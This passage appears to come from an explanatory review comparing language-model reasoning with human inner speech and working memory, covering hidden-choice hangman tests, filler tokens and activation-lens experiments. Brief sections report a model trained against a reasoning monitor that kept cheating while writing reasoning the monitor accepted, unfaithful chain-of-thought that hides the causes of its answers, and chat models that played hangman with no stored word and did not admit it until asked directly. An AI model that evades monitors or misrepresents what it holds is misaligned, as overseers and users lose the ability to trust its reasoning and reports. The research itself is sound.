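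The argument does work if the secret can vary, so that the same visible conversation could go with "planet" in one game and "jungle" in another. Under that condition, the theorem states a limit that follows from how activations work, which is that an agent that sees only the conversation cannot hold a secret that the conversation does not determine. The theorem does not apply to the agent that always plays "planet", but that agent is a poor host because anyone who has played it once knows the word.

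Real models come close to such an agent. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their secrets, each model repeatedly gave the same few answers. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose "planet" most often, the smaller GPT-OSS 20B chose "python", and two sizes of Qwen3 tended to choose "elephant" and "apple".

### Forked games of hangman and diagnosis

Because nobody can see a model's secret directly, the same study used a forked dialogue, a conversation that the experimenter copies at one point and continues in several ways to see whether the answers agree. A simple program played hangman against the model for four turns. In one copy of the conversation, the program then asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five other copies, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the guesses so far, and one was the revealed word. The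 model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and had not given the secret away earlier.

In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and a program asked about symptoms, as a medical student might when practising with a chatbot. The candidates were the illnesses that fitted the answers so far. Baldelli and colleagues ran each game 50 times for each combination of model and method. The table shows the percentage of runs passed, for hangman first and then diagnosis.

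| What the model could read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Also notes from a ready-made memory system (best of four) | 6 / 4 | 14 / 50 | 6 / 20 | 8 / 28 |
| Also all its own earlier reasoning | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Also a private note, rewritten after every turn | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

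To judge the first row, one needs to know how often a model would pass by guessing. Suppose it has no secret and says yes to each candidate with probability p, independently in each copy. It passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, which has probability

p × (1 − p)⁴

The chance of passing by guessing is highest, at about 8 per cent, when the probability of saying yes, p, is 0.2. A model that said yes half the time would pass only 3 per cent of the time. With 50 runs, the hangman scores of 2 to 12 per cent are about what guessing produces. Retaining the models' reasoning raised the scores to between 82 and 98 per cent. Among the plain models, GPT-OSS 120B often accepted several words in hangman, while GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected all the candidates, including the one it had revealed in the other copy.

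GPT-OSS 120B scored 26 per cent on diagnosis, well above what independent guessing allows. It may have passed some runs by arriving at the same favourite each time, since it strongly preferred sarcoidosis, a disease that causes inflammation in several organs. A model that picked sarcoidosis in every copy of the conversation would say yes to it and no to the rest, and would pass without storing anything. This may also explain the 50 per cent it scored with one of the memory systems, whose notes recorded the user's questions but not the secret. Passing this test is therefore weaker evidence of private state when the model's choices are predictable.

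Retained reasoning helped less in the diagnosis game. Qwen3 32B's low score there has little to do with memory, because the model tended to name its illness in the conversation before anyone asked. Results also varied between runs. With retained reasoning, GPT-OSS 120B passed 82 per cent of hangman games in the main experiment, but at least 94 per cent when Baldelli and colleagues repeated the game with the split after two, four, six or eight turns. The plain model passed 8 to 18 per cent in the same check, a gap far too large for this variation to explain.

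The researchers also tried hangman in three commercial chat services in November 2025. The summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY" on the first turn. When asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini 3 said no, and the new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE". GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played along, and did not admit that they had no stored word until asked directly. These are single conversations, so they don't show how common the problem is. If a system like this played the patient for a student practising diagnosis, the student would have no sign that the illness had changed.

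### Whether stored text counts as memory

In hangman, the private note worked about as well as keeping the model's full reasoning and took up roughly a tenth of the space. After each turn, a separate step read the model's reasoning and reply and rewrote the note under three headings: goals, facts and current observations. In one game the facts included the secret word "puzzle". The model did worse when it had to decide whether to update the note. Qwen3 32B passed 12 per cent of hangman games this way, against 92 per cent when the update was automatic. The four ready-made memory systems failed because they stored what was already in the conversation, such as the user's wish to guess the letter H.

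Baldelli and colleagues call the private note a working memory, and took its headings partly from Baddeley's model. Huang and colleagues would call it a bypass. They compare it with a calculator, noting that schools still test addition even though calculators make arithmetic easy, and they want models that can hold a hidden value without relying on any text.

The two positions disagree mainly about which system to judge, and less about the evidence. The model together with its note-taking software has private state, because it can hold a choice, update what it knows about it and answer accordingly without showing it to the user. Under a functional definition, it does not matter that the choice is stored as text. But the neural network inside the system reads the word "puzzle" from its context window as it reads anything else, and a person who keeps glancing at a secret word on a slip of paper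 has given no evidence of remembering it. The network alone has not passed this test for any choice it could not recompute.

### Which models keep their reasoning in late 2026

Because retained reasoning made so much difference, a model's result on a hidden-choice test depends on whether the software around it keeps reasoning between turns. OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent, so anything from an earlier turn must be included again in the new request. Until recently, reasoning from earlier turns was usually left out. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, describes how the software discarded it. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described the same practice for Claude in October 2025. For the GPT-OSS models that Baldelli and colleagues tested, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw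 chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer.

The defaults have since changed for some models. This table combines the rules OpenAI gave for its models in November 2026 with the rules for Claude from Anthropic's developer page *Extended thinking*.

| Model | Does the model see its reasoning from earlier turns by default? |
|---|---|
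| OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 | No |
| GPT-5.6 models | Yes, if the developer links or resends the earlier responses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and earlier Claude models | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude models numbered 4.6 or higher | Yes |

According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 also supports the feature. These rules apply to the interface that developers use to send requests, and a chat app may handle reasoning differently. Neither research team scored a model that keeps its reasoning by default. Such a model would probably pass the forked hangman game far more often than the plain models did, because it would have its earlier reasoning available, much like the models whose reasoning Baldelli and colleagues kept.

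Keeping a model's reasoning between turns only helps if the model wrote its choice there. Anthropic states that newer Claude models determine how much to reason and may skip it on easy requests when the developer has chosen a low effort setting. "Think of a word" is a very easy request, so a model at that setting may not reason about it. Anthropic's *Thinking* adds that some models, including Claude Opus 4.8, do not reason in this way unless the developer turns it on. The scripted replies that Huang and colleagues used cause the same problem, because a reply written by the experimenter has no reasoning for the software to keep.

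Researchers who run such tests through the developer interface can also lose the reasoning by accident. Anthropic sends it to the developer in encrypted form, and the developer has to return it unchanged with the next message. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* explains that with Claude Fable 5.1, an experimenter can safely fork a conversation by adding different questions at the end. Changing an earlier message makes the interface reject the request or, if the developer prefers, drop the reasoning that came after the change. Anthropic enforces this by default for accounts created since 31 August 2026. OpenAI's interface similarly removes reasoning after an edited message from GPT-6.2 onwards, and for all models when a conversation moves to a different model family. The request still succeeds, so an experimenter who does not check the response for a record of removed reasoning could wrongly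 conclude that the model cannot keep a hidden choice in mind.

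## Is a written chain of thought a form of inner speech?

A model playing hangman could keep to its secret word by writing it in its reasoning, much as a person might by silently repeating it. But written reasoning is closer to talking aloud than to inner speech, because it leaves a record that other people can read. The best reason to think it resembles either is that it often improves the answer. However, meaningless text also improves some answers, and written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced the result.

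### A point-by-point comparison

| | Private speech | Inner speech | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | The speaker, though others can hear it | The speaker alone | The model's own later steps, and anyone with access to the text |
| Whether it guides action | Yes, on Vygotsky's account | Often, though people can manage without it | Often, though some of it may have no effect |
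| Form | Full sentences that shorten as the child develops | Often fragments | Usually full sentences, often more than the task needs |
| Access | The speaker and anyone nearby | The speaker, by introspection | The model, while the software keeps the text in the context window |
| How long it lasts | Gone once spoken | Gone unless the person rehearses it | Stays word for word |

Children direct private speech at themselves, but training can shape a model's reasoning to suit a reader. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes work in which Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of cheating. Under strong training, the model could keep cheating while writing reasoning that the monitor accepted.

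A written chain of thought also differs from inner speech in who has access to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people know their own inner speech in a way that nobody else does. A model has no such special access to its written reasoning, since a second model given the same text could continue the reasoning as if it were its own.

Some researchers compare written reasoning to note-taking because it lasts. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) likens it to a notebook in which people work through a sum so they don't have to hold the steps in short-term memory. The comparison suits storage, since the written words stay available without rehearsal. It fits less well with how a model produces the text, which is word by word, with each word depending on those before it, as in speech.

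Another objection draws on Vygotsky, who held that thought and speech develop separately in young children and later intertwine. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) argues that language models resemble the earlier stage, when a child uses words to get things done rather than to represent the world, and that models need to be taught to think with symbols. If so, producing fluent sentences about a problem is not enough to count as verbal thought.

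### The inner voice of a larger system

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Buckner asks whether a language model could be the inner speech of a larger system. Buckner thinks a language model alone is a poor candidate for a mind because it lacks lasting memories, stable goals and a settled point of view. But it could supply the words that connect the system's other components, such as those for vision, planning and movement.

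Google's Inner Monologue robot is one of Buckner's examples. In a simulation, a person asked it to move all the blocks into mismatching bowls. One component described the scene in words, the language model wrote a goal for each block, and another component reported in words whether each move had worked. These went into a single text that the language model read before choosing the next step. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and the text recorded this as the reason the move failed, the model proposed finding a lighter block.

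In such a system, words direct attention and keep a plan on course, two functions that Vygotsky and his successors attributed to self-talk. The system also avoids the problem of audience, because the text passes between its own parts. However, Buckner's proposal leaves open whether an ordinary chat model, without the other components, has anything like inner speech.

Buckner discusses two objections to making inner speech so central. The first is that some people report almost no inner speech and still reason well. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) found that such people did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. The second comes from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who argues that inner speech can't carry messages between parts of the mind, because it would have to be a string of imagined sounds and also contain its own interpretation,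 and it can't be both. Buckner replies that systems like the robot make this testable, because researchers can check whether the other components can use the language model's text.

*MIRROR* (Hsing, 2025) adds an inner monologue to seven chat models. Between turns, the software prompts the model to write separate notes on the user's goals, its own reasoning and what it should remember, then condense them into a first-person summary that it reads before its next reply. Hsing tested this on 337 conversations in which the user mentions something important to their safety and later asks a question that it affects. In one, a user traumatised by avalanches asks about a skiing trip after several turns on other subjects. The models gave a suitable answer 84 per cent of the time with the monologue and 69 per cent without it.

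This is good evidence that the software helps, but weaker evidence that self-talk does. The hangman players also did better with a private note, and "secret word: puzzle" would not normally be called inner speech. Hsing predicted that a first-person account would work better than a third-person one, but the three predictions Hsing reports confirming are about other parts of the design. One was that the benefit would grow with the demands on attention. The benefit was greatest in the most demanding conversations, at 41 per cent above the model's usual score, but it was smaller with two conflicting preferences to weigh (16 per cent) than with none (21 per cent).

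Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, compare hidden reasoning with the inner monologue in which people reflect on their own states. They count a model's report about itself as introspection if it is accurate and was partly caused by the internal state it describes. They asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and concluded "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and concluded "high". The temperature influenced the report through the sentence the model had written.

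Comșa and Shanahan offer these as examples, and note that the model's judgement was not always accurate and that a newer model could do the same reasoning in text hidden from the user. But anyone who read the two sentences could have drawn the same conclusions. Comșa and Shanahan accept this, because they follow theories on which people understand their own minds in much the same way as they understand others'. On theories in which people have a special view of their own minds, the elephant test would be closer to overhearing oneself.

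### Self-talk at play and under load

*Private speech*, published in January 2026, tested whether models produce self-talk like that of children. In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with blocks on the floor, then let it produce 20 short replies, each following on from the last. They ran this eight times and removed descriptions of actions, such as walking over to the blocks, which left 509 utterances. Two researchers sorted these into the ten categories that psychologists use for children's private speech, including plans, commands to oneself and descriptions of the task, and agreed closely.

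They then compared the share of utterances in each category with the shares in two studies of children. The correlation was 0.01 with the first, from 2003, and 0.93 with the second, a 2021 study of Turkish children. The two studies of children had a correlation of only 0.13 with each other. The researchers suggest that the type of play matters more than who is talking, since the 2021 study and their own involved free play, whereas the children in the 2003 study had to copy a model.

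A correlation across ten categories can depend heavily on one of them. Descriptions of the task or surroundings, such as "so many toys!", made up 48.8 per cent of GPT-4o's utterances and were also very common in the 2021 study. More importantly, GPT-4o had no blocks to build with, so its words could not guide any building, and the experiment tested how well it writes a child's lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a relevant comparison by Daniel Gregory, in which an actor who speaks a script is representing someone's speech, whereas a person in conversation is simply speaking.

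The prompt invited self-talk, so the researchers added a small exploratory test without that invitation. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model, lists of 100, 200 or 300 items, followed by "Now recall the list in order." They chose this older model because more advanced ones made no mistakes. With the long lists, the model added unrequested remarks, including "its a more challenge" and "as best you can". With lists of seven items, it recalled everything and made no remarks. The researchers compare this with children's private speech, which peaks when a task is hard.

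They identified the self-talk by finding text that was not part of the list, and they don't report how often it occurred or whether it went with better recall. *Private Speech Amount Positively Predicts Memory Performance in Young Adults* (2023) reports that adults told to talk aloud during a memory task did better when they talked more. The model's remarks could equally be a by-product of failure. A model that has lost its place in a long list still has to produce a next word, and "as best you can" reads like the end of an instruction to someone else.

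*Private speech* also describes a test by the philosophers Mann and Gregory (2024) on text-davinci-003, another early OpenAI model. They asked it whether it had inner speech, and whether pairs of words rhymed, which people often judge by saying the words silently. It said it had inner speech and did well on some of the tasks, but its answers about invented words were inconsistent and it gave contradictory reasons. Mann and Gregory concluded that its behaviour was not enough to credit it with inner speech.

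### Taking the written steps away

If written reasoning works like inner speech, removing it should harm some tasks more than others, and it does. Models rarely managed Huang and colleagues' number trick without written reasoning, while de Langis and colleagues found that it had no reliable benefit for reading span. Buckner cites an early case in which adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of a 2022 version of GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent.

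Models can often solve shorter problems without written steps. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and told ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. The models did worse than with written steps but still solved most of the puzzles.

Two 2025 studies suggest that reasoning models write more than they need to. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* made models skip the thinking stage and write several answers instead. On two sets of formal proofs, which a program can check, this matched or slightly beat full thinking (36.4 against 34.8 per cent solved on one set, 6.9 against 5.5 on the other) with about a quarter of the text. The comparison favours skipping, because the models got several attempts instead of one and the checker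 picked out any that succeeded. They also still wrote out steps, since a formal proof is a series of them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* discouraged a small reasoning model from writing words such as "wait". The model then used about 1,000 fewer tokens per answer and solved almost as many maths problems at every level of difficulty.

This pattern of selective harm differs from the one Baddeley's theory suggests for people, which separates verbal tasks from visual ones. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that written reasoning particularly helps with serial problems, where each step needs the result of the one before. The number trick consists almost entirely of such steps, while copying a list has none. The separation between verbal and visual tasks is not perfectly clean in people. Buckner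 describes an experiment in which repeating sentences made adults worse at finding their bearings, a spatial task, when they had to combine the shape of their surroundings with other cues.

### Dots in place of words

Writing out its reasoning gives a model text it can use in later steps. It also gives the model more positions at which to compute, because the layers run again for every token and later positions can use the results. To separate these two effects, researchers replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots, which is the same for every question and carries no information about the answer.

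Early results suggested that the words in a chain of thought matter, not just its length. Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced models' reasoning with dots and found no benefit over answering at once. But Brauer and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt found filler text helped several newer models without special training, and that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent on questions that link three facts.

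Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They put filler (dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet) between the question and the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without filler and then with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54 → 72 | not given |
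| Recall two facts and add them | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Find a name, then its last letter | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally as filler, and scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question it has just read.

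Counting aloud harmed the recall of Baddeley and colleagues' volunteers, whereas here counting raised the model's scores. The procedures differ, since the volunteers counted while reading the words and the researchers usually supplied the model's filler. But Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, also benefited when it wrote the filler itself. When told not to reason in words, it complied in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7 to 45.8 per cent.

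Baherwani and colleagues found a more erratic pattern in 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. They tested 17 kinds of filler on multiplying four-digit numbers, working out nested sums and counting variables in computer code. Filler improved some models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. In Qwen3 235B, every kind of filler helped with counting variables, none helped with nested sums, and some helped with multiplication. The kinds that harmed the model most when it had no worked examples helped it most when it had ten. In Qwen3.5 397B, lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy from about 90 per cent to almost zero, because the model stopped answering in the required form and produced long outputs.

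Extra thinking may not fully explain why filler helps. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3 235B no worked examples, filler still improved its multiplication even if the filler positions had no access to earlier text, including the question. Those positions therefore could not have been working on the problem. The researchers suggest that filler may also change how the model spreads its attention.

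*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that adding spaces, line breaks and similar blanks raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12.4 points. Smaller models usually gained more.

Baherwani and colleagues state, however, that filler helps less than written reasoning steps, and Brauer and colleagues found that the two work differently inside DeepSeek V3. Brauer's group read intermediate results from the model's activations as it solved the equations. With dots, these results were spread across the filler and followed the same order, from earlier layers to later ones, as when the model answers immediately. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. Dots seem to give the model more room for its usual calculation, while written reasoning breaks the calculation into stages. Buckner suggests, only as a hypothesis, that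 "um" and similar pauses might give people time in a similar way.

### When more writing makes a model worse

If written reasoning works like human verbalisation, it should sometimes make performance worse, as describing a face can make it harder to recognise later. Several studies have found that reasoning can make a model's answers worse, though apparently for different reasons.

*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that longer reasoning helped models answer questions about what a speaker means but hurt on questions based on tricks of wording or naive errors in physics. On those questions, models sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people know and believe. Failures were associated with long reasoning, and limiting its length reduced them.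 The long reasoning therefore caused some of the failures, whereas the association alone could have meant only that models write more when they are stuck. The models also tended to start from one of the answer options and justify it, and they did better when they had to reason before looking at the options.

According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses two explanations for the fall. Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that each step carries some risk of error, so errors build up over a long chain. The other explanation is that the model's attention cannot handle so much text. Either explanation could also apply to a person doing a long sum on paper.

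Neither explanation resembles what happens with faces. Describing a face means turning something seen into words, whereas most of the questions that models got wrong were already in words. A closer counterpart to the human result would be a vision-language model that recognises a face correctly until it has to describe it.

### Length, difficulty and practice

Models tend to write longer reasoning for harder problems, much as people tend to talk to themselves more when a task is harder. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a study of seven reasoning tasks, including arithmetic, logic and puzzles about abstract shapes. A model wrote more about the problems that took people longer on average, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89.

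Some of this could be trivial, since a longer problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to restate. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for length in a task where people and models chose the more likely of two explanations. Item length predicted how long people took (a correlation of 0.67), but after removing its influence, the researchers still found a clear relation between people's times and the reasoning length of GPT-OSS 120B.

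*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) varied the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models, which limits how much they may write, and found that this did not change how closely their effort tracked people's. The paper warns that token count is a coarse measure of computation. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* notes that a correlation does not show that people and models solve problems in the same way.

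Models are also poor at matching the length of their reasoning to what a problem needs. The survey of reasoning models reports that their outputs on trivial problems were tens or even hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary models, with little gain in accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a finding that wrong answers to hard problems, including competition mathematics, used 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought far more often. These findings are compatible with the correlations, because a model can write more on hard problems than on easy ones and still write too much on both.

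Evidence about practice is thinner. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that the best length of reasoning shrinks as models become more capable, but this finding concerns only the length that works best, and it comes from comparing stronger models with weaker ones, not from following one model as it practises. Baherwani and colleagues describe something nearer to Vygotsky's account, in which spoken words become silent. Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school maths problems in writing, then removed more and more of the written steps as training continued. By the end, the model answered over half the problems correctly with no visible reasoning. This only partly resembles Vygotsky's account, because the researchers removed the steps, while a child's private speech goes quiet on its own.

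### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

A chain of thought is unfaithful when it misrepresents what produced the answer. Brauer and colleagues summarise several demonstrations. Turpin and colleagues biased the worked examples that a model read before a question, and the model gave plausible reasons for its answer without mentioning the bias. Chen and colleagues put hints in the question and found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used at rates often below 20 per cent. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar rationalising in ordinary comparison questions with no planted bias or hint.

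In these cases, the reasoning leaves out a cause. Written reasoning can also contribute nothing to the answer, because the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote it. Baherwani and colleagues cite Boppana and colleagues (2026), who could read a model's final answer from its activations long before a monitor could detect it in the written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argue that this matters less for hard tasks, because a model that must write out the steps to reach the answer also has difficulty hiding what it is doing from a monitor.

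For Vygotsky, self-talk is a tool, and it can be useful without including everything that influenced the speaker. A child who says "the red one goes on top" is not explaining why she likes red. Reasoning that omits a hint can therefore still play the role of self-talk, as long as its steps help to produce the answer. Idle reasoning can't play that role, because it doesn't guide the answer. A related point has come up in the dispute over correlations with human thinking time. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* cites one side's reply that reasoning need not be faithful to account for how much effort human thinking takes.

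People's reports about their own minds can be unreliable too. Comșa and Shanahan cite psychological work, going back to Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, that casts doubt on whether people have direct access to their mental states. This work includes research on choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make. One theory is that people often explain their own behaviour afterwards by guessing, as they would for a stranger.

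Models can also describe doing things they have no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it. Its account included reading the poem aloud several times. A person who misremembers writing a poem is at least describing something people do. Comșa and Shanahan think the model most likely imitated the accounts that human writers give.

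People also give unfaithful reports of their reasoning, so such reports are a poor reason to deny that a written chain of thought resembles self-talk. A better test is whether the words affect the answer, and this is easier to check in a model than in a person. Researchers can delete one sentence from a model's chain of thought and see whether its answer changes, whereas psychologists can only disrupt a person's inner speech more broadly, for example by making them count aloud.

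## Do models hold words in mind that they do not write?

Models can answer some questions that need an intermediate step without writing that step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8", although "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The correct answer doesn't show whether the model worked out that the animal is a spider and then recalled how many legs spiders have, or learned in training that mentions of webs and legs tend to go with eight.

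Sonnet 4.5 gets nearly all questions of this two-step kind right, and Claude Opus 4.5 answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 at once, which takes three operations. Other silent tasks, such as adding two recalled facts or doing Huang and colleagues' number trick, usually defeated the models that tried them. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can complete before it has to write something down. (Filler text can extend this a little.)

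### Reading unwritten words from activations

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it uses a word such as "spider" to work out its answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later.

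A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives how much one number in the model's final layer changes when one number in an earlier layer rises slightly. For each layer ℓ, the lens averages these tables:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers the positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

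lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of words.

An activation for "spider" pushes the model towards "8" in the question about legs, but towards other words in other texts. Averaging over many texts should largely cancel out these particular effects, leaving the general tendency to produce "spider".

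To answer the arithmetic question, Opus 4.5 has to calculate 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's actual depth. The lens showed none of the three numbers in roughly the first third of the layers. The number 21 reached the top of the list at around layer 71, 42 reached it about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

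A number could appear in the lens without affecting the answer, so the researchers also changed the numbers in Sonnet 4.5. They measured how strongly an activation pointed towards each of two words, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation alone. Each of these swaps made the answer in the last column the model's most likely one:

| Unwritten word | Replacement | Answer that follows |
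|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49 |
| 42 | 63 | 70, which is 63 + 7 |
| 21 | 63 | 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7 |
| doubled | tripled | 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7 |

Replacing different values with the same number, 63, led to different answers, so the model was calculating with these values and not just repeating them. But replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to do the first addition in a form that the lens can't read.

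Only a few words are strongly active in the lens at once. The J-space is the part of the model's activations that a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has five properties that psychologists associate with thoughts a person is aware of. People can report such thoughts, control them, reason with them and use them for many purposes, while much routine processing goes on without them.

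### Reporting an unwritten word

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output just before the model answered "Soccer". This match is partly built into the method, because the lens picks out activations that lead to words. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" is better evidence, because it made the model say "Rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether other activations for the same concept could produce the report equally well. They split the model's representation of each concept into its J-space part, which typically made up 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder with equal strength did so in 5 per cent, and never when they also held the J-space fixed.

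Their other test of reporting adapts one from Anthropic's 2025 work on introspection. Researchers tell the model that someone may have inserted a thought into its activations and ask what it notices. In the 2026 version, they added one J-space pattern, such as the one for "lightning", while the model was reading the question. The model named the inserted word in most trials, and "lightning" did not appear earlier in its reply.

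This is stronger evidence of introspection than Comșa and Shanahan's elephant test, because nobody could infer the inserted word from the text. It is weaker evidence that the model noticed an intrusion, because a model that has to name a thought may name whichever word is active. When the researchers inserted nothing and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely choice was "elephant", a word that had also ranked high in the lens while it read the question.

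In seven further conversations, the user asked the model to choose something and not reveal it yet. The word the model later gave was typically already at or near the top of the lens's ranking while the model was reading the request. A model that settles on a word this early could settle on the same one again on each turn of a game with a hidden choice.

### Holding or suppressing a word during another task

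To test deliberate control, Gurnee and colleagues made the model copy an unrelated sentence, such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", while following a second instruction. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top word in the lens across a range of layers as the model wrote "crookedly". Other layers showed "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the lens switched to the next piece of "crookedly". The copied text contained no sign of the second task.

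The experiments with counting aloud showed that people find a similar combination difficult. The model's writing did not block its unwritten words in the same way, which suggests that those words do not depend on the same channel as its output.

Much of the effect in these tests comes from simply mentioning the concept. The researchers compared several kinds of wording, using five to eight versions of each. If the prompt did not mention the concept, it almost never reached the top of the lens output. A bare mention put it there in most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept left the rate at about the level of a bare mention. The rate fell well below that level only when the prompt said the concept was irrelevant to the task, and this reduction is the best evidence of control.

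Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that concepts were less active when the model was told not to think about them than when it was told to. The difference is clear when the instruction calls the concept irrelevant, but much less clear when it directly prohibits thinking about it. Direct prohibitions work about as badly on people, who think of a white bear more often after someone tells them not to.

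The model also had poor control on a harder task, silently counting the characters in each line of a passage. Between 14 and 56 per cent of the numbers at the top of Opus 4.5's lens were correct, depending on the wording.

In another test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested 40 concepts. The model copied perfectly every time, but the forbidden concept appeared in the lens in nearly every trial. Words for failure also appeared in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" in 82 per cent. These words never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret the words as the model monitoring its own failure. They acknowledge that they have not shown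 that failure causes the words, and the prohibition alone might cause them.

Two other experiments support the idea that the model can hold a word separately from what it reads or writes. In one, the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" became much more prominent in the lens, but the reading from a separate probe for Python code, which ignored the J-space, hardly changed. Real Python code changed that reading strongly. The instruction therefore added a word with little change to how the model represented the code.

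In the other experiment, the model read clues such as croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country they implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space barely affected its ability to name the implied country, but it failed about five times as often when it had to name a different one. The model seems to need the word "France" in those layers to avoid writing it.

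### How many words fit

The J-space holds about 25 active word patterns at a time, and these account for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because several patterns can belong to one idea. For example, after the model read the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

To measure capacity more directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ranked among the top 25 in the lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at any point, and this number did not grow as the list went on. That count combines all the relevant layers, and a single layer held only one or two. When all 80 words came from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after a few items, including words the model had not yet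 read. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour pushed out most of the animals.

Six unrelated words is close to Cowan's limit of about four chunks, but Cowan's limit is on what people can recall. A word that leaves the model's J-space is still in the context window, so the model's limit is on what it has ready to use at one moment.

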